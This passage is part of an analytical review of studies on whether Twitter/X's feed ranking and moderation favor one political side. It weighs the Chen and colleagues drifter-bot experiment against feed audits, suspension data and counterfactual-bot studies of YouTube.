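This result does not rule out platform bias. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones after all the adjustments (p < 0.001). Holding Musk's attention constant is also awkward because he owns the platform. If the algorithm gives extra reach to accounts he favors, and he favors conservatives, the platform is politically biased even if none of its code refers to politics. However, the data show only a correlation, and Musk may have been replying to accounts that were already doing well in the ranked feed.

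Replies may explain why left-leaning people see so much from the other side. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared their two feeds. Ranking was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The data date from September and October 2024. Replies made up only 6.8% of the users' interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn a great deal from them, and the pattern was stronger for Democrats, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). A Democrat who argues with conservative posts would then receive more of them. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed in August 2026 that predicting replies had been the main source of such posts, and said a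 change in July had greatly reduced them. X may therefore no longer have the tilt that researchers measured in 2023 and 2024.

The supply of posts has also changed. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) reports that engagement with contentious accounts rose after Musk bought the platform, and attributes this mainly to an influx of sympathetic users who expected looser moderation. Stray (2026), in *What Are the Politics of a Platform?*, cites figures showing that left-leaning users posted 45% more often than right-leaning ones in 2020 but 5% less often in 2024. Stray guesses that Musk is not deliberately tilting the ranking, though outsiders can't be sure.

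If ranking by engagement favors one political side, that is still platform bias in the sense used here, because the company chose that ranking and a chronological feed would not produce the same result. This is a weaker charge than political favoritism. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the same kind of ranking could amplify other political views in a country where other material attracts more engagement.

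### News in users' feeds

One dataset seems to contradict the claim that Twitter moved right under Musk. Deen Freelon and colleagues collected the feeds of about 900 Twitter users and scored the news in them using ratings of more than 3,400 news sites from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Stray reports that the average score was slightly left of center before Musk bought Twitter and had not changed six months later. Furl's *What's in your PIE?* describes PIEGraph, the software used in this work, which approximates what each user sees and links it to survey answers about politics and media habits.

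The finding is good evidence against a sudden rightward shift in the news that people saw. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because an average can be left of center while ranking moves it to the right. In the 2023 feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, for example, liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones, but ranking boosted the conservative posts more. News was also only 10.5% of the content in Freelon's data, and the ranked feed in 2023 favored activists over news organizations. The collection ended in April 2023, when Twitter cut off access to its API, so it doesn't cover what happened later.

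Other evidence suggests that ranking does not always narrow people's news. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported an audit of 243 users in late 2023. The ranked feed contained less news than the chronological one, but the news was of higher quality and matched users' own politics less closely.

### The charge that moderators targeted conservatives

Many conservatives believed that Twitter was working against them, and they expected Musk's purchase to bring proof. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, collected their tweets. The podcaster Liz Wheeler predicted that publishing the algorithm would reveal how badly it "stifles conservatives AND artificially promoted leftists". Nicole Saphier, a Fox News contributor, wondered how much her following would grow once Musk removed "the censorship algorithms". Another user asked Musk to use Twitter's logs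 to show which accounts the company had shadow-banned, meaning that it had limited their reach without telling their owners.

The evidence on ranking contradicts Wheeler's prediction. Twitter released code for its algorithm on 31 March 2023, and in the feeds recorded a month earlier, left-leaning accounts lost exposure. The 2020 experiment had found higher amplification for the mainstream right two years before Musk took over.

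The charge of bias against conservatives is strongest when it concerns suspensions. A suspended account disappears from both the ranked and the chronological feed, so comparing the two feeds cannot detect the loss. Twitter could have amplified the conservatives who remained while removing others unfairly. The charge also still has official backing, though that does not show it is true. Efstratiou and colleagues note that in 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, under the second Trump administration, began investigating alleged censorship of conservative voices.

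Twitter did suspend conservatives more often. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 election campaign. By mid-2021, those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to have been suspended as those who had shared a pro-Biden one.

But the same conservative users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, and their accounts looked more automated. Either difference could lead to unequal suspensions even under a rule that ignores politics. Suppose Twitter suspended everyone who shared more than a fixed number of false stories, and 20% of one group but 5% of the other did so. The first group would lose four times as large a share of its accounts.

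Mosleh and colleagues conclude that unequal sanctions do not necessarily mean the company is biased. They could not see why Twitter suspended each account, so they do not show that it was neutral. To test that, researchers would need enforcement records showing whether liberals and conservatives who broke the same rule received the same penalty.

### The dispute over source lists

The defense of neutral enforcement depends on who decides which sites are unreliable. If academics and fact-checkers lean left, their lists may include some sites because they are conservative, and a policy based on those lists would only appear neutral. The same objection applies to the drifter study's list of unreliable sites.

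The choice of labels can affect the results. Huszár and colleagues classified American news outlets twice, once with ratings from AllSides and once with ratings from Ad Fontes Media. With the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets on both sides more than centrist ones, and the right only marginally more than the left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left had unusually low amplification, 10.5%, while most of the other categories differed little. The two organizations largely agreed about right-leaning outlets but not about left-leaning ones, which Ad Fontes tended to place closer to the center.

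Mosleh and colleagues tested the objection by replacing the experts' ratings of news sites with those of ordinary people. They used trust ratings from politically balanced groups, and then from Republicans alone. Conservative users still shared more links to low-quality sites with both sets of ratings. With the balanced ratings, the pattern also appeared in seven other datasets covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023.

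A left-wing bias among experts cannot explain a gap that remains when only Republicans rate the sites, although ordinary people can be wrong about a site's accuracy and may distrust one just because they have never heard of it. This makes it less likely that the low-credibility links in the Right drifters' timelines simply reflected the politics of the people who compiled the list. The support is indirect, because Chen and colleagues did not rescore the drifters' links with ratings of this kind.

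## Where the views part: the feed measured, the number of bots and the size of each effect

Chen and colleagues and their critics mostly measured different things. The drifters showed what can happen to a newcomer placed in a network, while the comparisons of feeds showed what ranking adds for an account that already has a network. The two sides disagree about which feed the drifters read, how the effects compare in size, how much fifteen accounts can prove, and whether an account that acts at random can represent a person.

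### The feed the drifters read

The drifters read their home timelines through the API, which supplied a chronological feed. According to Twitter's developer page *GET statuses/home_timeline*, the request returned the most recent tweets and retweets by a user and the accounts that user follows. X states that this version of the API, the one available in 2019, returned results in reverse chronological order. The request returned 15 posts by default, the same number from which the drifters chose. According to *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2026), the API has never supplied the ranked feed.

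People who opened Twitter saw a different feed. When the company introduced ranking in 2016, it began placing about a dozen selected tweets at the top of the timeline, according to AdExchanger's *Twitter Pulls The Trigger On Non-Reverse Chron Timeline*. It chose them partly based on what each user had engaged with and what similar users were doing.

The feed test therefore compared the tweets of a drifter's friends with the latest tweets of the same friends, so it would probably have shown a difference near zero however strongly ranking favored one side. It could have detected cruder interference, such as Twitter withholding some friends' tweets from the chronological timeline. But ranking isn't needed to explain the small differences it found, because the 50 latest tweets come from whichever friends have just posted, and those friends may not be typical. In November 2022, Duskin and colleagues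 found that the chronological feeds of right-leaning accounts were more conservative than the average account they followed, while those of left-leaning and neutral accounts were more liberal.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate personalized ranking. Yet they start from "the political neutrality of the news feed curation" when they argue that nothing points to intentional interference. They had not observed that curation, so the premise is stronger than their evidence.

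The same limitation helps their case in another way. The drifters were pulled to the right although no algorithm ranked their own feeds, so a network can evidently pull a newcomer to one side without such ranking. Ranking reached the drifters directly only through trending topics, which supplied the item a drifter acted on in 9% of activations (4.5% for tweets, 3.5% for likes and 1% for retweets). The program never chose a new friend from trends.

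Even so, the pull might not have existed on a Twitter without ranking. Most of the people around the drifters had ranked feeds, which influenced what they liked and retweeted and, judging by the 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, probably whom they followed. Ranking could therefore affect the drifters indirectly, through those people's likes, retweets and lists of friends.

Researchers could measure the direct effect of ranking a user's own feed with pairs of drifters that start from identical accounts. One would choose its actions from the chronological feed and the other from the ranked feed, which a program can read by logging in through a web browser. If both moved equally far, the direct effect would be small. The indirect effect, through other users' feeds, is much harder to test because only the company could put whole communities on chronological feeds and check whether newcomers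 to them still drifted to the right.

### Ranking against networks in November 2022

Duskin and colleagues came closest to repeating the drifter experiment with the ranked feed included. They created 20 accounts, two for each of ten candidates in five close US Senate races, and each account began by following its candidate. From September 2022, one account in each pair followed people whom its friends had retweeted, six at a time, twice a day. The other followed people from "Who to Follow", Twitter's box of suggested accounts. None of the 20 accounts posted or liked anything.

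Between 2 and 25 November, starting six days after Musk's purchase, the accounts logged in twice a day and recorded the first 50 tweets in each feed. The researchers dropped two accounts that had incomplete data because Twitter had restricted the accounts, which left 18 accounts and 90,544 tweets. They scored each tweet's author from −1 (left) to +1 (right), according to which political influencers the author retweeted. They sorted the 18 accounts by the average score of their friends. Five had left-leaning networks (average −0.65), eight had neutral ones (−0.04) and five had right-leaning ones (+0.72).

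The average author in the ranked feed was 0.12 further right than in the chronological feed. The difference between a right-leaning and a left-leaning network was 1.54, about 13 times as large. Duskin and colleagues conclude that the choice of network matters more than the algorithm, which supports the emphasis Menczer's group places on connections.

Most of the 1.54 difference between the left-leaning and right-leaning feeds follows from how the researchers defined the groups, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks. They sorted the accounts by their friends' politics, and the two groups' networks already differed by 1.37. A chronological feed consists of those friends' posts and retweets.

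The two numbers also measure different things. Suppose a platform has equally many users in left-leaning and right-leaning networks, and their chronological feeds average −0.77 and +0.77. The gap between the two groups is 1.54, but the average across the platform is zero. If ranking then adds 0.12 to every feed, the platform's average moves right by 0.12. A person's network can thus determine most of what that person sees while the company's algorithm produces the entire overall tilt. Networks would produce an overall tilt of their own only if one side's networks pulled harder than the other's, as Chen and colleagues argue the conservative ones did in 2019. The gap of 1.54 is not evidence of such an imbalance.

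The shift of 0.12 also meant different things for different accounts. For left-leaning accounts, ranking cut the share of tweets about the election from 30.5% to 24.9%. Authors who stay out of politics score zero, so part of these accounts' shift to the right may just reflect fewer political tweets. The shift is clearer for the neutral accounts, whose chronological feeds were to the left of their networks and whose ranked feeds were to the right. Ranking also raised the share of tweets by politicians from 2.9% to 5.4%, with the largest effect in right-leaning networks.

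Duskin and colleagues measured misinformation in two ways. They checked whether a session (one login by one account) showed at least one tweet related to any of 135 false, misleading or unsupported election rumors, and they looked at links to sites on a list of unreliable sources.

| Network | Feed | Sessions with a rumor | Sessions with a low-quality link | Low-quality share of all links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
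| Left-leaning | Chronological | 2.5% | 28.8% | 3.8% |
| Left-leaning | Ranked | 0.4% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Neutral | Chronological | 2.6% | 43.8% | 11.0% |
| Neutral | Ranked | 6.0% | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| Right-leaning | Chronological | 14.2% | 92.5% | 31.5% |
| Right-leaning | Ranked | 28.3% | 27.1% | 29.3% |

In the chronological feeds, accounts with right-leaning networks saw far more of both, which matches what the Right drifters saw three years earlier. Ranking doubled how often those accounts saw a rumor. The changes for the other two groups were not statistically significant.

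All groups of accounts saw fewer low-quality links in the ranked feed, mainly because it contained few links of any kind. The right-leaning accounts saw 2,394 links in their chronological feeds and 270 in their ranked ones. The low-quality share of links was higher in the ranked feed for left-leaning and neutral accounts and not detectably different for right-leaning ones. A measure based on links, such as the one Chen and colleagues used, can therefore miss misinformation that ranking spreads through tweets without links.

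Twitter itself also helps shape an account's network. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, examined how the networks of the same experiment's accounts had grown. In late 2022, Twitter's suggestions led the accounts into dense neighborhoods where people followed each other back, like those Chen and colleagues found around the Right drifters. Yet these networks were less politically uniform than the ones built from friends' retweets, and the accounts in them had fewer chances to see false election stories. The drifters imitated Twitter's suggestions by following friends of friends, which may have kept them closer to one political camp than the real suggestions would have.

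To compare the effects fairly, researchers would need to start liberal and conservative accounts in equally dense networks and let the ranked feed influence whom the accounts follow over several months. If the conservative accounts still ended up further from the center with only chronological feeds, the network would be having an unequal effect, but the algorithm would be the better explanation if the imbalance appeared only with ranked feeds. A test outside an election season would also help, because the 2022 figures come from the weeks around the midterms.

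### Three drifters per group

Chen and colleagues' smallest p-values come from treating each day of each drifter's data as a separate observation. Three drifters tracked for about 129 days give 387 observations per group, but the days aren't independent. A drifter that has joined a busy conservative circle by day 60 will still be in it on day 61, and its new followers on both days have the same cause. The daily test is good evidence that these particular drifters gained followers at different rates, but much weaker evidence of what would happen to another drifter that started from *Breitbart News*.

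The relevant sample size is three drifters per group. With one growth rate per drifter, the gap between Right and Left narrowly misses significance, and so does the gap between Left and Center (p = 0.054). Chen and colleagues reply that all their methods give consistent results, and that those with more observations give more significant ones. The direction is the same each time, but the added significance comes largely from counting the same drifters again every day.

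Three accounts per group are too few to settle much. On 14 November 2019, every Right drifter had more followers than every Left one, but the closest two were only 21 apart (145 against 124), while counts differed by up to 80 within the Right group and 71 within the Left. The group averages differed by 95 followers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 188 and a p-value of 0.047 in a standard t-test. The growth rates of the same drifters gave a p-value of 0.060, so whether the result meets the usual 0.05 threshold depends on the measure used.

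A simpler test avoids the t-test's assumption that the counts follow a bell curve. Six drifters can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. In two of those splits, one group contains the three highest counts and the other the three lowest. Chance alone would therefore separate the groups this completely 10% of the time, which is the lowest probability this test can give with three drifters per group.

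The five groups can be paired in ten ways, and Chen and colleagues note that correcting for this many comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Among the tests with one value per drifter, the Right's networks would still be significantly denser than the Center's, but not than the Left's. The Right's faster follower growth compared with the Center's would narrowly miss the threshold.

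Another weakness is that each group had only one initial friend, so comparing Right with Left in this experiment also means comparing *Breitbart News* with *The Nation*. Adding more drifters of the same design would not separate the two comparisons. The two sources had similar total followings in October 2020, 1.5 million and 1.2 million, but *Breitbart News* was about three times as popular with its own side (61% against 20%). A source that most of its own side follows may give a newcomer a better start, whether the source is on the Right or the Left.

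The other groups allow a partial check of this explanation. *The Washington Post* was about twice as popular with its own side as *The Wall Street Journal*, yet the Center-Right drifters averaged more followers than the Center-Left ones, so popularity can't be the full explanation. But the remaining four groups are in exactly the order that popularity would predict, from *USA Today* at the bottom to *Breitbart News* at the top. The correlation of 0.52 that Chen and colleagues report has a p-value of 0.049 and is based on fifteen drifters with only five different initial friends among them.

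Chen and colleagues address the related concern that *Breitbart News* might have led its drifters to misinformation because of its own low credibility. They accept that other initial friends could test this, but warn that choosing sources to remove the link between conservative politics and misinformation might produce a less representative group of accounts. That warning is fair if the aim is to describe a typical conservative newcomer, but less helpful for finding out whether conservatism itself made the difference.

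In the study's list of news sources, *National Review*, a conservative magazine, is a suitable match for *The Nation* because each had a 20% following on its own political side. If drifters that started from *National Review* still gained more followers and joined denser networks, popularity would no longer be a good explanation for the gap. Using several initial friends on each side would be better still. If the true gap in followers were half the one observed, and drifters varied as much as these did, about 13 drifters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 0.05 level.

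Two Right drifters were suspended in mid-November 2019, which further reduced the evidence from the right. The Right group supplied 352 daily observations for the feed test, while the other groups each supplied 381 to 393. The suspensions barely affect the follower counts above, which date from about the same time, but the end of the Right group's political trajectory depends heavily on one account.

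Both suspended drifters were Right ones, which may add to a suspicion that Twitter targets conservatives. If Twitter had picked two of the fifteen drifters at random, the chance of both being Right would have been about 3%. Chen and colleagues don't give the reason for the suspensions. The Right drifters also followed the most accounts and saw the most low-credibility links, either of which could have led to behavior that broke Twitter's rules against spam or abuse. A single incident can't show whether politics played a part, so answering that would take Twitter's enforcement records for the two accounts.

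A larger repeat would be difficult. OSoMe archived the drifter program in August 2023 and estimates that collecting the data for a similar experiment would take several months. The ethical objection also remains, since more drifters would share more falsehoods. Duskin and colleagues avoided that harm by keeping their accounts silent, but silent accounts can't show whether partisan posts attract followers.

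### Random choices and real people

Even a thousand drifters would act at random, unlike people. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) explain why this difference matters in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. Audits with bots had found that YouTube's recommendations lead towards extreme videos, while records of real users suggested that recommendations were not the main reason people watched them. The researchers built a simulation in which both findings could be true.

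It contains 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from Far Left to Far Right. Each item has a utility for each user, which measures how much that user wants it, and extreme items have high utility for only a few users. The recommender finds the ten users whose past choices are most similar to a given user's and suggests 20 items that they consumed. As a baseline, the researchers calculated what share of each topic a user would choose from the whole catalog without recommendations:

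relative utility of a topic = utility of the topic's items ÷ utility of all items

If a topic's relative utility to a user is 25% but the topic makes up 50% of what the user consumes, the recommender has amplified it.

When simulated users picked recommendations at random, they saw more and more extreme material wherever they started. For those who began with one Far Right item, the Far Right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users of the same recommender instead followed their own preferences, they never chose extreme topics more often than the baseline.

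Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe their model as something like an "existence proof". They tried only one set of parameters, and their simulated users' preferences never change, which rules out radicalization by assumption. The model shows that random bots can give misleading results, but it doesn't establish that the drifters did. It also simulates recommendations that respond to a user's choices, whereas the drifters read a chronological feed.

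The objection applies to the drifters mainly through the accounts they followed. A liberal who follows a stranger and then sees a stream of conservative posts will often unfollow, whereas a drifter chooses whom to unfollow without regard to politics. The Left drifters' movement toward the center may therefore exaggerate how far real liberals would move. The error could go the other way for the Right drifters, because a committed conservative might seek out more partisan accounts than a program acting at random would find.

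The drifters were also unusually active. Chen and colleagues based the bots' 20 to 30 daily actions on a sample of active accounts, and the drifters posted or retweeted about 200 times a month. Among the less active three quarters of US adult users, the median user posts zero times a month, according to survey figures cited by Duskin and colleagues. Attracting followers by posting is probably a minor part of Twitter for most people, though it matters for those who produce nearly all of its content.

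Defenders of automated audits reply that random or passive accounts are useful because they have no preferences. Efstratiou and colleagues agree that such accounts show what a platform does before a user's own behavior influences it. They also report the common criticism that an algorithm's output depends on users' past behavior, so a researcher who ignores that behavior cannot determine what the algorithm amplifies. They addressed this problem by comparing two feeds of the same real person.

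Another solution is to keep using bots but give each one a real person's viewing history. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, drew on the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. They selected 125 viewing histories, 93 of them with heavy far-right viewing. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one choosing the top suggestion beside the video, one a random suggestion from the same list, and one a random suggestion from the homepage.

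The difference in partisanship between the first bot's videos and another bot's measures how much the person's own preference adds to the effect of the recommendations. If a person's videos average 0.20 on a left-to-right scale and the recommended ones average 0.15, the difference is 0.05. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found positive differences for all three rules, so real people watched more partisan material than the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A supplementary experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

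A researcher who had watched only the bots that followed recommendations would have seen some receive partisan videos and might have blamed YouTube. The drifter experiment has the same gap, because it has no real users to compare the drifters' movement with. But the YouTube result can't be assumed to apply to Twitter. It covers only desktop viewing after YouTube made major changes to its algorithm in 2019, and the bots compressed months of activity into a few days.

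In a 2024 audit of Twitter, Duskin and colleagues compared automated accounts with 928 real users who followed the same Senate candidates. The networks that the automated accounts built from Twitter's suggestions were less polarized than those of the real users. This fits the YouTube finding that people's own choices can be more partisan than a platform's suggestions, although the real users had built their networks over a longer time and with Twitter's help.

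The YouTube method would be hard to copy on Twitter because a bot can replay a person's follows and likes but can't make the same strangers follow it back. A more practical test would use records of real accounts that joined in 2019 and first followed *The Nation* or *Breitbart News*, and compare their first five months with the drifters'. If the real liberals moved toward the center as the Left drifters did, the drifters would be reasonable stand-ins for newcomers. If the real liberals stayed where they began, the net pull to the right would mostly result from the drifters' random choices.
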